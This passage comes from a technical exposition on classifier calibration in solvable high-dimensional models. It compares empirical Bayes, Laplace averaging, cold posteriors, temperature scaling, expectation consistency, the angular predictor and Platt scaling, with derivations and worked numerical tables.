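The free entropy is stationary in all six overlaps and conjugates, so only its explicit dependence on $\lambda$ contributes to the derivative, which is $-\tfrac12(q+V)$. The evidence is therefore stationary when

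$$\lambda\,(q+V)=1 .$$

The left-hand factor $q+V$ is the mean squared weight under the posterior, and the rule sets the prior variance equal to it. For the true posterior $q+V=1$, so the rule correctly gives $\lambda=1$. In the example it gives $\lambda\approx0.080$, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 3.54. A logistic student with infinite data scales up the teacher's weights by almost the same factor, 3.53.

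$\phi$ is an average over many training sets, while a user has only one. For linear regression, *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (2025) proves that the log evidence per weight of a single data set converges to its average over the true weights and the noise.

The evidence is also a kind of test loss. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing only the earlier examples. Its logarithm is therefore minus the sum of the log losses on the next example, for training sets of every size from 0 to $n-1$. Maximising the evidence should thus pick a $\lambda$ close to the one with the lowest test loss, without held-out data.

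### Averaging softens the confidence

Let $\hat w$ be the mean of the assumed posterior. For a fresh input, the score of a posterior draw is Gaussian around $\hat w\cdot x$ with variance $V$, so empirical Bayes reports

$$\hat f_{\rm eb}(x)=\sigma_V(\hat w\cdot x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat w\cdot x}{\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}}\right).$$

With $V=1.06$ the denominator is 1.19, so an input with a score of 2 gets probability 0.84 instead of 0.88. The predicted label stays the same, because the averaged curve crosses one half at the same place.

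The calibration formula needs only one change. Let $s_p$ be the score at which $\sigma_V(s_p)=p$. It replaces $\mathrm{logit}(p)$:

$$\Delta_p=p-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(m/q)\,s_p}{\sqrt{1-m^2/q+\tau^2}}\right).$$

In the example this gives $\Delta_{0.75}\approx+0.009$. The posterior mean without averaging gives $+0.046$. As the amount of data goes to infinity, the posterior shrinks to a point and the error tends to the $+0.017$ of logistic regression.

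### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation avoids sampling by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the ERM weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian $H$ of the summed training risk:

$$\hat f_{\rm Lap}(x)=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\mathcal N(w\mid\hat w_{\rm erm},H^{-1})\,dw=\sigma_{v(x)}(\hat w_{\rm erm}\cdot x),\qquad v(x)=x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

(The definition that Clarté and colleagues print has the fitted weights inside the logistic function, which would simply return the ERM probability. Their later formulas have the average right.)

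The centre of the Gaussian is the ERM solution, so the test error is exactly that of ERM. All that remains is to predict $v(x)$. Clarté and colleagues add a term $h\cdot w$ to the training risk. For any data set, the matrix of second derivatives of the minimal risk with respect to $h$, taken at $h=0$, is exactly $-H^{-1}$. They then differentiate the replica formula for the minimal risk in the same way, which gives

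$$H^{-1}\approx(\lambda I+\hat V\,\Omega)^{-1},$$

where $\Omega/d$ is the covariance of the inputs. For uncorrelated inputs $v(x)$ is then the number $V$ that the ERM equations already supply.

The second step is heuristic. The replica formula is proved for the minimal risk, but convergence of a function does not imply convergence of its second derivatives. The approximation is false for individual entries, as ridge regression shows. Clarté and colleagues conjecture that it holds for averages, meaning traces of $H^{-1}$ multiplied by a fixed matrix. This has been proved for the square loss. For logistic regression, they compared the predicted $v(x)$ with the Hessians of classifiers fitted at input dimension 256 and found close agreement, even with a penalty of $10^{-4}$.

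Solving the equations at $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$ allows a direct comparison. All five classifiers have a test error of 0.173 or 0.174.

| Classifier | $\lambda$ | Norm $\sqrt q$ | Variance averaged over | $\Delta_{0.75}$ | $\Delta_{0.9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | →0 | 4.63 | none | +0.099 | +0.118 |
| Laplace | →0 | 4.63 | 1.52 | +0.059 | +0.066 |
| ERM | 0.08 | 3.02 | none | +0.024 | +0.015 |
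| Laplace | 0.08 | 3.02 | 0.95 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.08 | 3.39 | 1.06 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

Laplace removes only about 40% of the unpenalised student's overconfidence. With the penalty that maximises the evidence, it turns mild overconfidence into mild underconfidence. Empirical Bayes uses nearly the same variance as Laplace in that case, but a different centre. The logistic posterior is skewed, so its mean has a larger norm than its mode, and Laplace centres its Gaussian at the mode.

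Laplace is always less confident than ERM because the logistic curve is concave above zero, so averaging lowers any probability above one half. The size of this reduction need not match the ERM student's error.

On separable data, the mismatch becomes extreme as the penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero, because $V$ grows like $1/\lambda$ while the norm of the weights grows only like $\log(1/\lambda)$. The spread of the Laplace posterior eventually becomes much larger than the scores, so the Laplace probability of almost every input tends to 1/2, while the ERM probability tends to 0 or 1.

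### More weights than samples

In the plain linear model, adding weights also adds input dimensions. The random features model separates the two, so Clarté and colleagues could vary $d/n$ while keeping $n/D$ fixed, where $D$ is the dimension of the raw input. Their main experiment uses $n/D=2$, error-function activations and a teacher with logistic labels whose score contains extra Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The oracle's error is 0.332. Simulations at $D=200$, averaged over 30 trials, lie on the theoretical curves for $d/n$ up to about 5.

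With almost no penalty, the test error shows *double descent*, rising to a peak as $d/n$ grows and then falling again. The peak occurs where the training data become separable, which for labels this noisy is near $d/n = 1/2$. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the test error removes the peak, and the error then changes steadily with $d/n$.

Averaging over a posterior hardly affects accuracy. At the $\lambda$ that minimises the test error of ERM, the errors of empirical Bayes and ERM differ by an amount of order $10^{-5}$. At the evidence-maximising $\lambda$, the error of empirical Bayes is slightly higher than the best one, and very close to that of ERM with $\lambda$ tuned on the test loss, as the chain-rule argument suggests.

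The calibration results at $p=0.75$ differ much more:

- Nearly unpenalised ERM is overconfident throughout, with a peak at the separability threshold. The peak reaches 0.25, the error of a student whose confidence carries no information.
- ERM tuned on the 0/1 error is also overconfident throughout, and tuning does not remove its peak near the threshold. Empirical Bayes with that same $\lambda$ behaves in the same way.
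- ERM tuned on the loss is much closer to calibrated. It goes from overconfident to underconfident as $d/n$ grows.
- Empirical Bayes with the evidence-maximising $\lambda$ has a calibration error close to zero that varies monotonically with $d/n$. It was also the best calibrated at the levels 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95.

Clarté and colleagues infer from the first curve that adding parameters can improve calibration when the number of samples is fixed. However, their appendix plots the nearly unpenalised student at $\lambda=10^{-4}$, and the improvement depends on this small penalty. The penalty keeps the norm finite beyond the threshold, and the norm falls as extra features widen the margin, which reduces the overconfidence. If the penalty vanishes, the norm diverges for every $d/n$ beyond the threshold, and $\Delta_{0.75}$ stays at 0.25.

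With $n/D=10$ and no extra noise, the calibration curves have no peak, and the errors of ERM tuned either way and of evidence-maximising empirical Bayes are much closer together. The Laplace classifier is underconfident there once $d/n$ is large enough. It is also underconfident with all three penalties when $n/D=20$ and the teacher's squared norm is 50 instead of 1, which makes the labels much less noisy. In the main experiment, the Laplace classifier helped the two most overconfident students and harmed the one tuned on the loss. Someone without access to the true probabilities could not tell in advance whether it would help or harm.

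### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and calibration?

Clarté and colleagues describe the difference between the two ways of tuning as a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The $\lambda$ with the lowest error leaves the student overconfident, and the methods that calibrate well have slightly higher error.

Their experiments count against the word "fundamental". They took the student tuned on the 0/1 error and applied temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant fitted on held-out data. This cannot change a predicted label, so the student kept the lowest error of any ERM classifier. Its calibration error at 0.75 fell to about 0.001, and the peak at the separability threshold disappeared. They recommend this combination in their conclusion.

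The conflict arises from tuning $\lambda$ alone, because $\lambda$ sets both the student's angle and its length. Adding a second parameter that controls only the length removes the conflict. Evidence maximisation still has the advantage of needing no held-out data, though it requires sampling from a high-dimensional posterior.

### Cold posteriors in deep networks

Bayesian averaging does well in this model, but its results in deep networks are mixed. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the posteriors of a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a film review classifier. They raised the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. The ordinary posterior has $T=1$, and lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks.

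At $T=1$ both networks predicted worse than the same networks trained in the ordinary way. The image classifier improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and at $T=10^{-4}$ its averaged predictions beat a single trained network. The review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering $T$ also improved the image classifier's expected calibration error. The improvement at $T<1$ is called the *cold posterior effect*.

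Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the assumed prior and likelihood, $T=1$ was best, and their sampler agreed with a more exact one. On real data, changing the batch size or the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. They suspected the prior but did not establish that it was the cause.

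Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, review them:

- Data augmentation, which trains on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, can make the likelihood too weak when implemented naively. Repeating the experiments without augmentation eliminated the effect. But another group kept it even with a more principled form of augmentation.
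- Benchmark images have unusually clean labels, often because several people had to agree on them. The standard likelihood allows for more label noise than that.
- The effect grows as the training set shrinks, which points to a poor prior.

Marek and colleagues found that changing the scale of a Gaussian prior barely affected the confidence of the ResNet-20 posterior at $T=1$. They also found that a prior directly favouring confident predictions nearly matched a cold posterior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only when the resulting posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is itself a Bayesian posterior for another prior and likelihood.

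### Cooling in the solvable model

A cold posterior is the Gibbs measure of the earlier sections with $\beta=1/T$, so the replica equations cover every temperature. In the table, empirical Bayes is the case $T=1$, and ERM with the same $\lambda$ is the limit $T\to0$. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0 raises $\Delta_{0.75}$ from $+0.009$ to $+0.024$ and leaves the test error at 0.173. The change is small because cooling removes the softening but also moves the centre from the posterior mean to the posterior peak, which has a smaller norm, and these two effects nearly cancel.

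Cooling never helps, on average, when the assumed model is the true one, since the Bayes-optimal predictions have the lowest expected log loss. It can help when $\lambda$ is far too large and the posterior underfits, which agrees with the underfitting argument, but only a little. At $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=10$, the posterior variance is about 0.08, and averaging moves the probabilities towards one half by only about 2%. Cooling can undo only that shift, and the weights remain much too short. The large gains that Wenzel and colleagues measured must therefore come from something that a linear classifier with a single-peaked posterior lacks.

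Barbier and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with the square loss and a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean of the weights has the same mean squared error at every temperature, equal to that of ridge regression. Temperature also loses its effect when data are plentiful. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that, as $n$ grows, the posterior prediction approaches that of a single fitted model uniformly over a range of temperatures. The proof assumes, among other things, that the posterior concentrates, which does not happen in the proportional regime, where $V$ stays of order one.

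Approximate sampling is another candidate, which can be checked in the linear model. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies the common method of fitting a Gaussian with independent weights to the posterior. In linear regression with the correct prior and noise, this Gaussian has the right mean. Its variance is too small in most directions but too large along those where the training inputs vary most. Averaged over the training inputs, the predicted variance is at least as large as the exact one. Cooling reduces the predicted variance, so a cold approximation can match the exact posterior better than a warm one.

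That theorem concerns the training inputs, and fresh inputs behave differently in the proportional regime. In the earlier square-loss example with $\alpha=10$, $\lambda=1$ and uncorrelated inputs, the independent-weights Gaussian gives every input a variance of $1/11=0.0909$. The exact posterior variance averages 0.0901 on training inputs but is 0.0990 on fresh ones. The approximation is therefore slightly underconfident on the training set and overconfident on new data, and cooling would worsen that overconfidence. For cooling to help on new data, the inputs must be correlated, so that fresh inputs share the dominant directions of the training set. Image data have strong correlations.

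Experiments on neural networks suggest that the choice of approximation matters. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ on three image data sets, without data augmentation. The choice of prior family made little difference. Methods that assume independent weights showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while ensembles of networks that repel one another in weight space were fairly stable across temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good log loss but considerably worse expected calibration error than the other methods. Cheng and colleagues chose each method's training settings by validation accuracy, which may have worsened the results on the uncertainty measures.

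## Can confidence be corrected after training?

Empirical Bayes reduces a classifier's confidence by averaging over many weight vectors. Another approach, which takes less computation, keeps the fitted weights and changes only the function that turns a score into a probability.

### Changing the length and keeping the angle

Suppose we divide every score of a trained logistic classifier by a constant $T>0$ and report $\sigma(\hat w\cdot x/T)$. Like any change in the length of the weights, this leaves the angle and the 0/1 error alone, and the norm becomes $\sqrt q/T$. A reported probability $p$ now corresponds to an original score of $T\,\mathrm{logit}(p)$, so the calibration formula becomes

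$$\Delta_p(T)=p-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T\,(m/q)\,\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\sqrt{1-m^2/q+\tau^2}}\right).$$

For $p$ above one half, the calibration error at level $p$ falls steadily from $p-\tfrac12$ to $p-1$ as $T$ grows, so exactly one $T$ makes it zero. Calibrating the unpenalised student at $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, which has a norm of 4.63, requires $T=1.73$ at $p=0.75$, 1.64 at 0.9 and 1.42 at 0.99. These values differ because no single norm calibrates the student at every level.

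This freedom also makes mean confidence a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some people estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach, by averaging $\min(p,1-p)$ over the reported probabilities. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) proves that changing $T$ can move this average to any value between 0 and one half without changing any predicted label. For the student above, the average before rescaling is 0.113, which would suggest that 11.3% error is achievable, but the oracle's error is 14.8%.

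### Two ways to choose the temperature

*Temperature scaling* chooses the $T$ that minimises the log loss on held-out examples. Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in 2017. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the one-parameter model back to David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They show that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum if the classifier mislabels at least one held-out example. If it mislabels none, the loss keeps falling as $T\to0$, and the correction makes the classifier more confident. A student with 82.6% accuracy has a 15% chance of making no mistakes on ten examples, so very small held-out sets are risky.

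*Expectation consistency*, which *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* introduced, chooses the $T$ at which the mean confidence on held-out examples equals the accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier has this property by the Nishimori identity. For a binary classifier, the mean confidence falls from 1 to one half as $T$ grows, so there is exactly one such $T$ if the classifier does better than guessing. (The paper has the mean confidence falling to zero, but with $K$ classes it cannot fall below $1/K$.)

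The two methods are closely related. Let $c$ be the confidence in the predicted label, and let $a$ be 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives the first condition below, and expectation consistency is the second:

$$\mathbb E\big[\,|s|\,(c-a)\,\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\,c-a\,\big]=0 .$$

Both methods set an average of the overconfidence to zero, but temperature scaling gives more weight to inputs with large scores. If the logistic curve had exactly the right shape, a single $T$ would remove the overconfidence at every score, and both methods would find it.

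For the unpenalised student, solving the two conditions with the Gaussian formulas gives:

| Correction | $T$ | Norm | Mean confidence | $\Delta_{0.75}$ | $\Delta_{0.9}$ | $\Delta_{0.99}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.63 | 0.887 | +0.099 | +0.118 | +0.042 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.61 | 2.87 | 0.830 | +0.015 | +0.004 | −0.006 |
| Expectation consistency | 1.67 | 2.78 | 0.826 | +0.008 | −0.003 | −0.007 |

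Either method removes most of the error, and expectation consistency does about as well as empirical Bayes did at these settings. These figures assume unlimited held-out data. Estimated from the curvature of the loss, the random error in $\Delta_{0.75}$ after temperature scaling is about 0.04 with 100 held-out examples and about 0.013 with 1000. Until there are thousands of held-out examples, their number matters more here than the choice between the two methods.

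### What rescaling does in the random features model

In the random features experiments of Clarté and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the calibration error at $p=0.75$ to about 0.1%, and the result was almost the same whether they first tuned $\lambda$ on the 0/1 error or on the loss. Temperature scaling also removed the peak near the separability threshold, because the peak came from the student's norm, which rescaling can correct. Empirical Bayes remained slightly better calibrated.

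After scaling, the variance of the Bayes-optimal probability at fixed confidence still rose near the threshold, because this variance depends on the angle. The student tuned on the 0/1 error had a lower variance, so it also gave better individual probabilities.

### When the label curve has the wrong shape

The difference between temperature scaling and expectation consistency grows when the labels do not follow a logistic curve. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* solves the self-consistent equations for three label curves: the logistic curve, a ramp that rises linearly from 0 to 1 between teacher scores of −1 and 1, and a step curve that is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. For each curve, it compares the two methods at a penalty of $10^{-4}$ and at penalties tuned on the 0/1 error and on the loss. Expectation consistency had the lower expected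 calibration error in every case.

For logistic labels, the advantage of expectation consistency over temperature scaling was only about 0.01 percentage points. For the step curve, the two methods' temperatures differed by about 30% at $\alpha=20$. In one example at $\alpha=20$ with the tiny penalty, the expected calibration error was 2.1% without correction, 1.2% after temperature scaling ($T=1.24$) and 1.0% after expectation consistency ($T=1.35$). The label curve for that example is not named in the paper, but the 9% difference between the temperatures fits the ramp.

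Under the ramp and step curves, inputs with large teacher scores have certain labels, so a logistic student is underconfident on many of its highest scores. Temperature scaling picks a lower temperature because its condition gives those inputs more weight than the other condition does.

With enough held-out data, temperature scaling by definition has the lowest log loss of any rescaling, so expectation consistency can outperform it only on other measures.

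The two methods performed almost equally well on real images, which the same paper tests with eight combinations of data set and network. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the methods gave temperatures of 1.37 and 1.38, and both reduced the expected calibration error from 5.3% to 1.9%. The largest error, 19.9% for a VGG19 on CIFAR-100, fell to 5.3% with temperature scaling and 4.8% with expectation consistency.

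A second test replaced the labels of about a tenth of the validation and test images with random ones, while the training labels stayed clean. The networks then made many confident mistakes. Temperature scaling gives these extra weight, and it chose a higher temperature than expectation consistency in all eight cases. Expectation consistency had the lower calibration error in six cases, and its error was 7% lower on average over all eight. On SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 8.3% to 10.7%, while expectation consistency lowered it to 7.5%. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the lower error, 3.6% compared with 5.0%.

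### The best function of the score

Temperature scaling can only stretch or compress the logistic curve, whereas the predictor of Li and Sur is the best of all functions of the student's score. They normalise the teacher so that its score on a fresh input has variance 1, and write $\sigma_*$ for the true label curve (for the noisy teacher, $\sigma_*(u)=\Phi(u/\tau)$). With $\theta$ the angle between student and teacher, their *angular predictor* is

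$$\hat f_{\rm ang}(x)=\mathbb E_Z\,\sigma_*\!\left(\cos\theta\;\frac{\hat w\cdot x}{\sqrt q}+\sin\theta\; Z\right),\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

For Gaussian inputs, the teacher's score given the student's score has exactly the distribution of the expression inside $\sigma_*$, so $\hat f_{\rm ang}(x)$ is the average true probability among all inputs with the same student score as $x$. Inputs with different student scores may get the same value $p$, but the true probability averages $p$ at each of those scores and therefore over all of them. This proves that $\hat f_{\rm ang}$ is calibrated. With the exact angle, the result holds in any dimension and for any student.

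The proof of optimality rests on a property of Bregman divergences. A strictly convex function $\phi$ defines the divergence

$$D(x,y)=\phi(x)-\phi(y)-\nabla\phi(y)\cdot(x-y),$$

which is the gap at $x$ between $\phi$ and its tangent at $y$. Let $X$ be the true probability of an input with a given student score, and let $\bar X$ be its average over all such inputs. For any prediction $y$, expanding the definition gives

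$$\mathbb E\,D(X,y)=\mathbb E\,D(X,\bar X)+D(\bar X,y).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $y$, and the second is zero only when $y=\bar X$. The average $\bar X$ is therefore the unique best prediction whichever divergence we use, and the angular predictor outputs this average.

If the student's weight vector is orthogonal to the teacher's, the corrected probability is the same for every input and equals the overall share of label 1. For the noisy teacher and the unpenalised student in the table, the corrected probability is $\Phi(0.355\,\hat w\cdot x)$.

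### Estimating the angle without the teacher

The angle involves the unknown teacher, but the equations for ERM allow us to estimate it from the training set. For uncorrelated inputs and a squared-norm penalty, they combine into $q=m^2+V^2\hat q$. All the terms except $m$ can be computed from a fitted classifier, so

$$m^2\approx\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{d}-V^2\cdot\frac1d\sum_{\mu=1}^n\ell'(y^\mu,\hat w\cdot x^\mu)^2,\qquad V=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}H^{-1}.$$

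The last term is the scatter in the weights due to finite data, and subtracting it leaves the part along the teacher. For the student in the table, the right-hand side is $21.4-1.9=19.5$, which gives $m=4.42$. Li and Sur use a more general formula by Pierre Bellec, which also covers correlated inputs with a known covariance and other smooth, strongly convex penalties. The error of Bellec's formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

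The formula gives $m^2$ but not the sign of $m$. We can estimate the sign by checking whether the scores and labels are positively correlated on held-out examples. The probability of getting the sign wrong falls exponentially with the number of held-out examples.

The method needs far fewer labelled examples than temperature scaling, but it assumes that we know the true label curve, including the noise level. For the noisy teacher, that means knowing $\tau$. Li and Sur also extend the predictor to several classes, where it depends on the angle between each student vector and each teacher vector. They know of no estimators for those angles.

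### When Platt scaling gives the same answer

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits two numbers on held-out data and reports $\sigma(As+B)$ for a score $s$. Li and Sur prove that it converges to the angular predictor as the held-out set grows, under two conditions. The true label curve must have the form $\sigma_*(u)=\Phi(au+b)$, and Platt scaling must use that same curve in place of the logistic one. As in the calibration formula, averaging a curve of this form over Gaussian noise gives another curve of the same family, here with

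$$A_*=\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt q\,\sqrt{1+a^2\sin^2\theta}},\qquad B_*=\frac ba\left(\frac1{\sqrt{1+a^2\sin^2\theta}}-1\right).$$

The held-out log loss is convex in $A$ and $B$, so its minimum converges to this point. Ordinary Platt scaling uses the logistic curve, which is close but not equal to $\Phi$. For a symmetric teacher, the best $B$ is zero, so ordinary Platt scaling has the same small errors as temperature scaling in the table.

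Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the scores that never changes a predicted label. Platt scaling with $B\neq0$ moves the decision threshold from $s=0$ to $s=-B/A$, so it can change the 0/1 error. The shift helps if the original threshold was in the wrong place, as it was in Li and Sur's main simulation.

They used $n=1000$ training examples and $d=2000$ weights, with correlated Gaussian inputs. Label 1 had probability $\sigma(3u+1)$, which made it the more common label. The student was a logistic regression without an intercept, with a penalty of $\lambda=0.25$ added to the summed loss. The constants they report imply an angle of about 61 degrees between student and teacher. At a student score of zero, the true probability of label 1 is then about 63%, but temperature scaling gives 50% for any $T$.

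Without correction, the student was badly miscalibrated, while the angular predictor was almost perfectly calibrated on 20,000 test inputs. The estimated inner product between student and teacher was 0.436, compared with a true value of 0.453. The sign check failed in 0.89% of 5000 trials with 100 held-out examples. Platt scaling was still poorly calibrated with 100 held-out examples but worked well with a large held-out set (20,000 examples according to the text, 2000 according to a figure caption). The fitted constants were $A=0.340$ and $B=-0.152$, while the formulas predict 0.299 and −0.160. Some difference is expected because the formulas replace the logistic curve with $\Phi$.

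Li and Sur also tested real image, text, chemistry and tabular inputs. The angle estimator was unstable on these inputs, so they simulated the labels from a known teacher and supplied the true angle. Over 20 tabular data sets, the mean expected calibration error was 0.026 for the angular predictor, 0.049 for Platt scaling with 100 held-out examples and 0.034 for Platt scaling with 500. The angular predictor had the lowest error on 15 of the 20 data sets.

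This comparison favours the angular predictor, which had the true angle and the true curve, while Platt scaling had only labelled examples. Even so, on one data set, motion-sensor recordings from smartphones, the angular predictor reduced the error only from 0.124 to 0.094. Isotonic regression, which fits any increasing function of the score, reached 0.033 with 500 held-out examples. Since the angle and the curve were known, the likely cause is that the scores were far from Gaussian. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples to spare has little reason to prefer the angular predictor.

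### Tuning when a correction will follow

A later correction changes what we should look for when we choose $\lambda$. Let $C$ be the true frequency of label 1 among inputs to which a classifier $\hat f$ gives the same probability. For the log loss, the split by Berta and colleagues into calibration and refinement errors is then

$$\mathbb E[\text{log loss}]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(C\,\Vert\,\hat f\big)}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,H(C)}_{\text{refinement error}},$$

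where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions and $H$ is the entropy. A perfect correction after training would remove exactly the calibration error.

The unpenalised student in the table has a log loss of 0.404, made up of 0.371 refinement error and 0.033 calibration error. Temperature scaling reduces the loss to 0.372, removing about 98% of the calibration error. It removes all of the calibration error for two Gaussian clouds with balanced classes and equal covariances, because dividing the scores by $T=q/2m$ meets the earlier condition for calibration at every level, that $q$ equals $2m$.

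Choosing the $\lambda$ with the lowest loss is a compromise between the two errors. Berta and colleagues used this model to measure how much lower the loss is when $\lambda$ is chosen for refinement and the classifier is then rescaled. The loss was 2% lower in one example in the proportional regime, with two samples per weight and a best achievable error of 10%, and up to 25% lower in other settings. Simulations with 2000 samples matched the theory.

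When most input directions carry similar amounts of information, the calibration error usually reaches its minimum at a stronger penalty than the test error does. The order is reversed when only a few directions are informative and many are useless.

They advise fitting a temperature for every candidate $\lambda$ and comparing the held-out losses after scaling. The same rule applies to the number of training epochs. In the Gaussian models, refinement error and 0/1 error both depend only on the angle, so choosing by accuracy would give the same $\lambda$. On real data the two rules differ, because accuracy ignores how far each score is from the threshold.

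In image classification with two network types on three data sets, stopping at the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling gave a lower final loss than stopping on the raw loss and then scaling. It was also more consistent than stopping on accuracy. On tabular data sets with at least 10,000 samples, it helped in most cases, while stopping on accuracy often gave a poor loss even after scaling. Results on smaller data sets were noisier because the same held-out examples are used both to fit the temperature and to choose the model.
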